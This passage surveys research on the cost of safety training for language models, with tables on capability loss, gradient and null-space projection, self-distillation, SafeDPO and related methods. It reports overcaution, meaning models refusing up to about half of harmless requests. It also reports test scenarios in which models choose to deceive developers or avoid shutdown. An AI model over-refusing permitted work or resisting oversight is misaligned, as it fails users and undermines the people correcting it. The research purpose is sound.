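Researchers measure over-refusal directly with prompts that sound dangerous but are not, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest is a common set of such prompts. Researchers also use test prompts from WildBenign, the harmless part of a larger jailbreak data set. The table gives results for s1.1 from Xie and colleagues, for the DeepSeek distillations and Qwen3 14B from Zhang and colleagues, and for Qwen3 8B from *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

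| Model | Safety training | Test | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 7B | DirectRefusal | XSTest | 0 | 50.2 |
| s1.1 7B | R1-ACT (judges harm before answering) | XSTest | 0 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | Short reasoning | XSTest | 0.8 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek distillation, 32B | Short reasoning | XSTest | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | Reasoning from a template | XSTest | 2.7 | 14.7 |
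| Qwen3 8B | Answers the model wrote itself | XSTest | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Answers the model wrote itself | WildBenign | 0.5 | 14.9 |

The last two rows describe the same trained model, which looks almost unaffected on one test and refuses about one request in seven on the other. All of these are open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The rates may be very different for the largest commercial models, whose safety training uses other data and methods.

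Including harmless examples in the training data greatly reduces over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal of up to 54.7% in models trained without them. Adding 100 harmless prompts to 1,000 harmful ones reduced this to 12% or less, but raised the attack success rate from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%. Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect with R1-ACT. Training on ten harmful examples from the set produced 56.2% over-refusal, three times the rate after training on the full set, which also teaches the model to recognise harmless requests.

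The mix of safety and general data can matter more than the number of safety examples. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Portuguese-language model whose developers varied the share of general data in its safety training from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share rose to 50%, then increased to 11.8% at 60%. The last rise is weak evidence because the percentages match 11, 2 and 4 refusals out of 34 test prompts. Safety started to decline once general data made up 40% of the mixture. *DataRx* (2026) reports the same conflict in three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on mathematics, where safer mixtures generally caused more over-refusal.

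The wording of the safe answers also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on explanations of why a request is harmful refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements, with or without explanations. This held for training sets of 256 to 2,048 examples. Models easily learn a stock phrase and repeat it in the wrong place, as Xie and colleagues observed when they read their models' refusals.

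Refusal rates are also a poor measure of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared a judge of harmful content with a judge of compliance and found that models complied more often than they produced harmful content. Some answers to harmful requests are therefore safe without being refusals. A study that counts only refusals as safe would miss these answers and rate a model as safer for refusing more than it needs to.

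### Proposed causes

One explanation for lost ability is that safety and capability pull the weights in opposite directions. Write g_s for the gradient of the safety loss and g_c for the gradient of a loss on general tasks. A small step of size η against g_s changes the general loss by approximately

−η · (g_s · g_c)

If the inner product is negative, a step that improves safety increases the general loss. If it is zero, the step leaves the general loss unchanged to first order. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses this approximation to limit the damage from safety updates.

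Mou and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the direction of a weight change affects how much capability is lost. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA changed the weights more in most layers, yet after SFT on safety data alone, Llama scored 53.5 on MMLU with LoRA and 9.3 with full fine-tuning. The main directions of the LoRA update had an overlap below 0.1 with those of the original weights, while full fine-tuning generally had an overlap above 0.4. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016, so the high overlap under full fine-tuning needs more explanation than the low overlap under LoRA. LoRA adapters for finance and programming overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter and did more damage, which also supports the idea that direction matters.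 But LoRA differs from full fine-tuning in other ways, and no experiment varied the overlap alone.

Safety training may also reduce reasoning accuracy because the safety answers read unlike the model's own. Xie and colleagues had s1.1 rewrite 600 DirectRefusal examples in its own words before training it on them. Reasoning accuracy after training was 66.4%, compared with 29.0% with the original wording. They also found that accuracy fell as the trained model's answers to mathematics problems became less similar to the original model's. That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that starts getting problems wrong will also write less similar solutions. The rewriting also replaced one fixed sentence with more varied reasoning, so the difference in accuracy may not be due to style alone.

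Fu and colleagues tested separately how safety training is affected by who writes the answers and by how the model trains on them. They started from five Qwen3 and DeepSeek-distilled models with an average reasoning score of 68.3. SFT on SafeChain answers from another model lowered the average to 63.8, while SFT on answers that each model had written itself lowered it to 64.8. When the models instead trained on new answers sampled throughout training, with a frozen copy of the model as the teacher, the average was 67.9. Using the model's own text recovered about 1 point of the 4.5-point drop, and changing the training method recovered about 3 more. This fits the earlier evidence that on-policy training causes less forgetting, although the last method also used a different loss function.

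The capability loss also depended on the model. With SafeChain, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 12.7 points and the 8-billion-parameter one lost none. The DeepSeek distillations showed the opposite pattern, losing 1.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 3.5 at 8 billion.

A third possibility is that short refusals teach the model to stop reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the reasoning in their safety examples and leaving it out of one set. The table gives average scores on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

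| Reasoning in the safety answers | DeepSeek–Qwen 7B | DeepSeek–Llama 8B | Qwen3 14B | DeepSeek–Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.4 | 47.2 | 80.0 | 73.5 |
| Long | 58.9 | 41.9 | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Short | 59.7 | 42.8 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Empty | 58.4 | 44.3 | 66.8 | 54.4 |

Short reasoning did no more harm than long reasoning, but empty reasoning badly damaged the two larger models. Qwen3's programming score fell from 63.9 to 25.9, while its score on AIME problems stayed at 80.8. The 32-billion-parameter distillation lost 40 points on MATH-500 and none on programming. The models had probably learned to skip their reasoning on some kinds of prompt, since a general loss of ability would be unlikely to affect the benchmarks so unevenly.

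The same experiments are evidence against the idea that training on another model's writing is harmful in itself. The short answers came from GPT-4o, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher after training on them than before. Replacing them with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave nearly the same result, 59.0. Unfamiliar text probably does the most damage when the learning rate is high or the answers all follow one pattern, and DirectRefusal training had both problems. Conflicting gradients could be the mechanism by which such training does damage, so that explanation is compatible with the other two.

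### Whether the tradeoff is unavoidable

Huang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. The closest theoretical support comes from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They study the reverse order, in which a developer fine-tunes an already safe model for a new task and adds safety data to the loss with weight λ. They prove that the resulting shortfall in task performance, measured as excess loss, is at most

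λ · Σ D(x) · KL( safe(x) ‖ task(x) )

The sum is over prompts that appear in both the safety data and the task data. D(x) is the prompt's share of the safety data, and safe(x) and task(x) are the target distributions of answers in the two data sets. For example, the shortfall is at most 0.1 nats if λ is 0.5, shared prompts make up 10% of the safety data, and the divergence on each is 2 nats. A larger λ strengthens the safety guarantee but weakens the task guarantee.

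This is an upper limit on the capability lost to safety training, so it cannot prove that any loss is necessary. If the two data sets share no prompts, the limit is zero. That conclusion assumes the model can learn the right answers to both sets of prompts at once, but in a real network an update for one prompt also affects the answers to others.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B and found a tradeoff as they varied λ from 0.1 to 0.9. Fine-tuning on code changes, which overlapped least with the alignment data, had the smallest shortfall. However, their alignment data was Orca, a collection of general instructions, so the experiment tested how well the model kept its general answers, not its refusals. They also tried keeping the weights close to those of the aligned model without using any safety data, which preserved alignment but limited what the model learned about the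 new task.

A conflict is unavoidable when the training data pairs the same prompt with different responses. Suppose a locksmith and a burglar send identical questions, and the response is always an answer in the task data and always a refusal in the safety data. With equal weights, the best policy answers half the time and refuses otherwise, giving a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, on both data sets. No optimiser can remove this loss without more information about who is asking. Some over-refusal on borderline requests may therefore be unavoidable. Algebra problems involve no such conflict, so the theory gives no reason to expect that safety training must reduce mathematical ability.

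Several results suggest that much of the measured loss of capability is avoidable. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute much of the safety lost during later fine-tuning to poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps rather than an inherent tradeoff. For safety training itself, the best counterexample to such a tradeoff is the 32-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained on short reasoning. The average success rate of attacks fell from 52.0% to 1.3%, over-refusal rose by less than a point and reasoning did not decline. The same data lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's reasoning score by 4.4 points, so a recipe that preserves capability in one model may reduce it in another.

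### Adding alignment data during pretraining

Developers can also start shaping a model's behaviour before it becomes an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. In one version, about 1% of the data consisted of added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. They tested the models by offering them two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown.

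The added documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions whose scenarios resembled those in the documents, and from 40% to 6% on questions from other sources. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model. The next table gives benchmark scores after this training.

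| When the documents were added | MMLU | ARC Easy (science) | GSM8K | PIQA (physical common sense) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| Throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Last 9% of pretraining | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
| Last 1% of pretraining | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, and the average loss of 2 to 4 points is small compared with the 31 points s1.1 lost with DirectRefusal. But some individual scores fell further. With documents throughout pretraining, the model lost 11 points on both ARC Easy and PIQA, and its PIQA score of 55 is close to the 50 expected from guessing between two options. The team lacked the resources to repeat the runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance or to the changed order of the training data.

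The method also addresses choosing the better of two described actions, which is a different problem from refusing a harmful request, and the models were too small for tests of long, autonomous tasks. The small loss of capability therefore doesn't show that teaching a model to refuse would cause an equally small loss.

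## Methods that reduce the cost of safety training

Much of the measured safety tax looks avoidable, and researchers have tried several ways to reduce it. Some methods remove the part of each update that would harm other abilities. Others train the model on safe answers close to what it would write itself. A third approach makes safety a condition that answers must meet, so that helpfulness cannot outweigh it.

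### Projecting the safety gradient

When the safety gradient conflicts with the gradient of a capability loss, gradient projection removes the opposing part. Take a model with only two weights, a safety gradient g_s = (1, −3) and a capability gradient g_c = (1, 1). Their inner product is −2, so a step of size η against g_s raises the capability loss by about 2η. *SAVeR²* corrects the safety gradient with this rule:

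corrected gradient = g_s − ( min(0, g_s · g_c) / |g_c|² ) · g_c

Here |g_c|² is 2, so the rule adds g_c once and gives (2, −2). This vector is perpendicular to g_c, so a small step against it leaves the capability loss unchanged to first order. The step still achieves 80% of the original reduction in safety loss, because the vector's inner product with g_s is 8 instead of 10.

Real steps have a finite size, however. Suppose the capability loss is half the squared distance from its minimum, so that lines of equal loss are circles. The corrected step follows the tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it. With η at 0.01, the first step raises the loss by ½ × 0.01² × 8 = 0.0004, compared with 0.0205 without the correction. If every later step is equally long, 2,500 of them double the capability loss from 1 to 2, even with a fresh projection each time. *SAVeR²* proves a general bound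 of this kind:

total loss of reasoning performance ≤ (L/2) · Σ η² |d|²

The sum is over training steps, d is the direction of each update and L is an upper limit on how sharply the reasoning objective curves. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps halves the bound, so a low learning rate still matters. The guarantee covers only the abilities in the chosen data, so a gradient from mathematics problems does not guarantee that translation ability is preserved.

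### Protecting several abilities at once

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes orthogonal gradient projection, which uses several small sets of general examples. Every few steps, the algorithm computes one capability gradient per set and converts these into perpendicular unit vectors. It then subtracts the safety gradient's component along each vector, even when that component would also improve capability. For example, a safety gradient of (3, −1) has a positive dot product with the capability gradient (1, 1), so the rule in SAVeR² leaves it unchanged. Orthogonal projection reduces it to (2, −2), which removes a component that would have improved both safety and capability.

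The main experiment used 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set of answer pairs labelled separately for helpfulness and safety. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after DPO. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | Safety (StrongReject) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Following precise instructions (IFEval) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
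| DPO | 97.7 | 66.2 | 41.2 | 0.3 |
| DPO, then weight averaging | 73.2 | 70.4 | 63.4 | 1.3 |
| DPO with general data added | 57.3 | 71.4 | 64.5 | 2.6 |
| DPO with projection | 85.9 | 71.6 | 63.8 | 3.1 |

Projection recovered most of the instruction-following ability lost during DPO, but it also lost 12 of DPO's 41 points of safety improvement. It did better than weight averaging, which reached a similar IFEval score but improved safety much less. The table includes only one averaging ratio, so another might have narrowed the gap.

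The paper's headline result is less impressive. For a Qwen model trained with SFT and then DPO, projection raised the "average gain" from 33.98% to 42.74%. This figure averages relative changes across ten tests, which gives great weight to tests with low scores. About 7.5 of the 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, where accuracy was 3.03% with projection and 0.53% without it.

The choice of reference data mattered, as the theory predicts. DPO lowered the Qwen model's SimpleQA score from 3.33 to 1.57. Projection with truthfulness data kept it at 3.17, but with helpfulness data alone it was 1.94. The directions also go out of date. When the algorithm computed them only once, the score was 1.50, no better than with ordinary DPO. Refreshing them takes time. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection and 2 hours 56 minutes with it. Mixing in general data took longer still, at just over four hours.

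### Keeping a layer's outputs fixed

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect what each layer computes instead of protecting a loss. A linear layer multiplies its inputs K by a weight matrix W. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer's outputs for those inputs stay the same. The researchers passed 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks through the model and recorded the inputs to each layer. They then restricted safety updates to input directions that the examples barely use, known as the null space.

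For the recorded inputs, an exact version of this constraint gives more than a first-order guarantee. If ΔK is zero in every layer and nothing else in the network changes, the outputs for those inputs stay the same after any number of steps. Real inputs rarely leave a direction completely unused, so the method accepts directions whose eigenvalue, which measures their use, is below 0.0005. Updates can therefore change the outputs slightly, and these changes can accumulate. Raising the threshold improved safety but lowered general scores, while recording more general examples had the opposite effect.

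The optimiser can undo either kind of projection. AdamW rescales the step for each weight separately. If it halves the first component of (2, −2), the result is (1, −2), which again opposes the capability gradient (1, 1). The projection has to come after the rescaling to keep the guarantee.

Niu and colleagues trained models with GRPO on about 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, using a classifier of harmful content as the reward. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the share of harmful answers fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench, both of which are sets of harmful requests. None of its scores on seven general benchmarks fell by more than 0.04 points. The largest fall for Llama 3 8B Instruct was 2.9 points, on AlpacaEval. None of these tests specifically measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the method may still increase such refusals without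 lowering the scores.

The same experiments compare projection with the usual KL penalty. GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but damaged their general abilities. Adding the penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety improvement, whereas projection largely kept both. Niu and colleagues attribute the lost safety to the penalty pulling the policy back towards an unsafe reference. Their explanation is convincing for harmful prompts, but they report only one penalty strength, β = 0.1. A smaller β might have given a better balance between safety and general abilities.

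### SAVeR² and its other ingredients

*SAVeR²* combines projection with several other measures to train reasoning models. Training starts with SFT on 100 harmful prompts, paired with responses that assess the request before refusing it. GRPO then runs on a mixture of harmful prompts, reasoning problems and harmless requests. For harmful prompts, GPT-4o scores whether the reasoning considers safety, whether anything harmful appears, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the refusal offers useful advice.

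On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, the method raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8 and lowered the average general score only from 65.5 to 64.8. Within that general average, the LiveCodeBench programming score fell more, from 39.8 to 33.7, which corresponds to a drop from 66 to 56 correct answers out of 166. On the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the method greatly improved the safety of the reasoning and lowered the MMLU score from 86.6 to 85.3.

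Projection explains only part of this. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 93.1 to 90.6 on MATH-500 and from 33.7 to 32.5 on LiveCodeBench, where the drop amounts to two problems. Leaving out the general reasoning data did at least as much harm, lowering the scores to 90.6 and 30.1.

The projection also does little to protect the abilities that safety training is most likely to damage. It would remove much of the safety gradient if the reasoning gradients strongly opposed it, so training selects the reasoning examples whose gradients oppose it least.

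Over-refusal remained a problem, even though the model kept nearly all its benchmark scores. Its average refusal rate on harmless requests was 4.7% before safety training. The rate rose to 47.7% after training without harmless requests and to 22.3% after training with them. Including them also lowered the average safety score on two tests from 99.0 to 96.1.

### Rewriting safe answers in the model's own words

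In distribution-grounded refinement, which Xie and colleagues tested on DirectRefusal, the model rephrases each chain of reasoning and each answer in an existing safety data set before training on them. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, a filter rejects it and the original text stays in the data. The decision to refuse still comes from the existing data set, but the wording is mostly the model's own.

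The main experiment used three safety data sets and the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, which averaged 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety before training.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

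Rewriting recovered 77% of the lost reasoning score for DirectRefusal but only 20% for STAR-1, whose original answers contain varied reasoning. Even the best rewritten set left the model 9 points below its starting score. On the 32-billion-parameter s1.1, rewriting DirectRefusal raised the reasoning score from 47.0 to 60.1, compared with 68.4 before safety training. Rewriting also made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, reducing the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak from 91.6% to 82.0%.

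A smaller test suggests that the remaining loss is avoidable. When Xie and colleagues trained only small added matrices on the rewritten answers, reasoning reached 59.2 and safety 98.7. The same procedure with the original answers left all three safety scores unchanged. The model apparently learned nothing from that run, which makes it a poor baseline for judging how much the rewriting contributed.

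### Learning from an instructed copy

Fu and colleagues use an instruction to get safe behaviour from a model, and train the model to reproduce that behaviour without the instruction. Their method, on-policy self-distillation, uses two copies of the same model. The student receives only the user's request and writes an answer. The frozen teacher receives the same request with an added instruction, which encourages refusal if the request is harmful and helpfulness if it is not. At every token of the student's answer, training reduces the KL divergence between the two copies' predictions for the next token.

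This works only if the instruction changes the teacher's behaviour. The researchers wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each turned an unsafe answer from the frozen model into a safe one. For the three instructions they tested in training, this rate ranged from 9% to 78%, and a higher rate led to a safer student in all three models. The method relies on behaviour the model can already produce, so it helps little when no instruction can elicit a safe answer.

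The main comparison was with ThinkSafe, which also obtains safe answers by instructing the model but then uses them as fixed SFT examples. The harmful-answer rates below are averages over three tests. WildBenign contains harmless requests. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, SFT | Harmful, self-distillation | WildBenign refused, SFT | WildBenign refused, self-distillation |
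|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek distillation, 1.5B | 73.3 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 27.0 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek distillation, 8B | 54.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 14.6 | 8.1 |

Self-distillation reduced harmful answers on four models and refusals of harmless requests on four. However, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model became much safer partly by refusing a fifth of the harmless requests, and the smallest DeepSeek distillation still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the harmful prompts. Self-distillation's advantage over SFT in reasoning averaged about 3 points and ranged from 0.7 to 4.2 points.

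Fu and colleagues attribute the advantage of self-distillation to concentrating its updates on the tokens where the instructed teacher and the original model diverge. SFT instead trains on every token of a fixed answer. On harmful prompts, the divergence peaked in the first 10 tokens, where an answer begins to comply or refuse, and faded after about 30. Accordingly, self-distillation was strongest against attacks that force the model to begin with a compliant phrase. On the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, these attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time after self-distillation, compared with 14.3% after SFT. Against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly revises its prompt based on the model's answers, self-distillation was worse than SFT on three of the five models.

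### Familiar text and the KL penalty

Training on text that the model already finds probable keeps it close to its starting point without a penalty term in the loss. SFT raises a token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so the strength is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.9 for one with a probability of 0.1. Answers in the model's own words contain fewer improbable tokens, so they change the weights less. But nothing in the loss limits the total movement, and a high learning rate or many passes through the data can still move the model far from its starting point. A KL penalty does increase as the model drifts, at least on the prompts where training measures it.

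Self-distillation is closer to an explicit penalty, since its loss is itself a divergence from a frozen copy. The instruction makes that copy a better reference for safety than the original model. Suppose the original refuses 20% of harmful requests, the instructed copy refuses 95% and the trained policy refuses 99%. Counting only the choice between refusing and complying, the policy's KL divergence is 1.54 nats from the original but 0.02 from the instructed copy. Using the original as the reference would therefore penalise the change that safety training is meant to produce. On harmless requests, the instructed copy should behave much like the original, so it can preserve normal answers.

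*RL's Razor* reports that on-policy training tends to find nearby solutions, and this tendency may also help. The main comparisons for refinement and self-distillation do not include a run with an ordinary KL penalty, so they do not show how much of the benefit a well-chosen β could have provided.

### Safe RLHF and the average cost

With a single preference score, a very helpful answer can win despite being harmful. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates the two qualities. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDPO*, describe its pipeline. A reward model learns from judgements of which answer is more helpful. A cost model learns from judgements of which is less harmful and from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Reinforcement learning then solves

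maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ C

where c is the cost, with values above zero for unsafe answers, and C is the permitted average. In practice, training subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, and raises that multiple while the average cost is too high.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still occasionally give a very harmful answer. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 99, the average is zero, which meets a limit of zero. The method also needs two learned models beyond what RLHF requires. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) describes constrained RLHF as computationally intensive and often unstable.

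### SafeDPO

The conference version of SafeDPO (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the stricter rule that every unsafe answer must have zero probability. The optimal policy then reweights the safe answers as in ordinary RLHF.

To train towards this policy, SafeDPO edits the preference pairs. If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places. If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped. Ordinary DPO then runs on the edited pairs, with one addition:

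loss = −log σ( β(m − m_ref) − s )

Here m and m_ref are the policy and reference margins after any swap. The extra margin s applies only when one answer is safe and the other unsafe. At s = 10, it raises the starting weight on such a pair from 0.5 to almost 1. Kim and colleagues prove that s does not change the optimal policy. The ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe answer is already infinite, so adding a finite margin makes no difference. *BSO* (2026) calls the margin a heuristic, since it does not follow from the objective.

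The proof of equivalence assumes that rewards are bounded, that the safety labels are correct, and that the reference policy gives safe answers at least some minimum total probability for every prompt. This last assumption is mild in theory, because a refusal is always available. But the result applies to the ideal optimum, and in real training an unsafe answer that appears in no preference pair can still gain probability, as with ordinary DPO.

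The reference policy has a narrower role in SafeDPO than in ordinary DPO. It sets the relative probabilities of safe answers and determines how far the policy must move to exclude unsafe ones. If a share p of the reference's answers are safe, excluding all unsafe answers requires a KL divergence from the reference of at least log(1/p), whatever the value of β. In the SafeDPO experiments, human judges rated 43% of the reference's answers as safe, which implies a divergence of at least 0.84 nats. On pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, the reference doesn't limit how large the margin can eventually become, as with any pair in DPO whose label is unanimous.

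Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. A cost model rated about 97% of the resulting answers as safe. Human judges rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's as safe. Both methods scored about 0.50 for helpfulness, against 0.87 for the SFT model. The prompts included many harmful requests, which a safe model should refuse, so much of that drop is expected. GPT-4 rated SafeDPO as the most helpful method, which suggests that GPT-4's helpfulness ratings partly reflect safety.

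XSTest shows the price of the stricter rule more clearly:

| Method | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safe answers to harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0 | 14.5 |
| DPO, pairs with an unsafe preferred answer removed | 0.4 | 26.5 |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0 | 81.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4 | 100 |

Removing bad pairs was far less effective than reversing them, because removing them doesn't teach the model to avoid the unsafe answer. SafeDPO's main tests include no mathematics, programming or general knowledge, so they measure over-refusal but not the other ways safety training can make a model less useful.

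### When the safety labels are wrong

SafeDPO lets a safety label overrule a preference label, so one mistake can reverse a pair or remove it:

| True situation | Labelling mistake | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers safe | Preferred answer marked unsafe | Swaps the pair and favours the less helpful answer |
| Preferred answer safe, other unsafe | Preferred answer marked unsafe | Discards a useful safety example |
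| Preferred answer unsafe, other safe | Preferred answer marked safe | Keeps the pair and favours the unsafe answer |
| Both answers unsafe | Less preferred answer marked safe | Swaps the pair and favours an unsafe answer |

If 5% of safe answers independently carry an unsafe label, 4.75% of pairs with two safe answers are reversed. The extra margin makes these errors worse. At s = 10 and β = 0.1, a wrongly reversed pair keeps a weight above 0.5 until its margin has moved 100 nats in the wrong direction. Labelling errors are probably most common on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where they would teach the model to over-refuse. The noise-corrected losses for preference labels would need a separate error rate for safety labels to help.

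### An anchor on each answer

*Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) tested SafeDPO on a wider range of open models. Of the existing methods tested, DPO and SafeDPO produced the safest models, but those models refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. IPO largely avoided these problems but improved safety only a little. DPO and SafeDPO both made the preferred answers much less likely during training on Gemma 2. On Llama 3.1, changing β did not predictably control how far either method moved the model from the reference policy.

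Their alternative, Suan, takes the reference out of the preference term and anchors each answer separately:

loss = −log σ(m + τ) + β · Σ log cosh( ½ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )

The sum covers both answers in the pair, and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The second term is lowest when an answer has the same probability as under the reference, and it grows as the answer becomes more or less likely than that. It therefore opposes likelihood displacement. With τ at 1, the first term gives a pair a weight of 0.27 when its two answers are equally likely, and less as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other.

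Suan made the model nearly as safe as DPO did, with less over-refusal and better answers. A larger β consistently kept the model closer to the reference. The comparison favours Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings but used published defaults for the other methods. Like DPO, Suan does not directly limit answers outside the training data.

### Which methods can be compared

Niu and colleagues ran the best-matched comparison between families of methods, using the same starting models and tests for null-space projection and Safe RLHF. The table shows the percentages of harmful answers on HarmBench and correct answers on GSM8K.

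| Training | Llama 3 8B: harmful | Llama 3 8B: GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B: harmful | Qwen 2.5 7B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 75.4 | 13.8 | 81.7 |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 57.3 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 80.2 |
| DPO on safety labels | 5.7 | 62.6 | 18.3 | 80.7 |
| Safe RLHF | 41.3 | 51.7 | 32.3 | 75.3 |
| Null-space projection | 0.2 | 76.4 | 0.5 | 82.0 |

Null-space projection performed much better in this comparison, but the result is weak evidence about constraints in general. Safe RLHF made both models less safe than they were at the start. These models had already had safety training, unlike the Alpaca model in the SafeDPO experiments. DPO on the helpfulness labels alone reduced Llama's safety even more, which suggests that those labels favour some harmful answers. Null-space projection trained only for safety, so it did not have to balance safety against helpfulness.

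Other comparisons fail because the measurements differ. SAVeR² and on-policy self-distillation were both tested on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, but its HumanEval score before safety training was 65.2 in one set of experiments and 56.1 in the other. That gap is larger than the effect of either method. The measured loss in performance from training on the same safety data can also vary widely. SFT on STAR-1 lowered the average reasoning score of s1.1 by 17 points in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, while *SAVeR²* reports a fall of 4 points in the average general score of a DeepSeek distillation of the same size. The models, benchmarks and training settings all differed, so a method that recovers 15 points in one paper is not necessarily better than one that recovers 3 in another.
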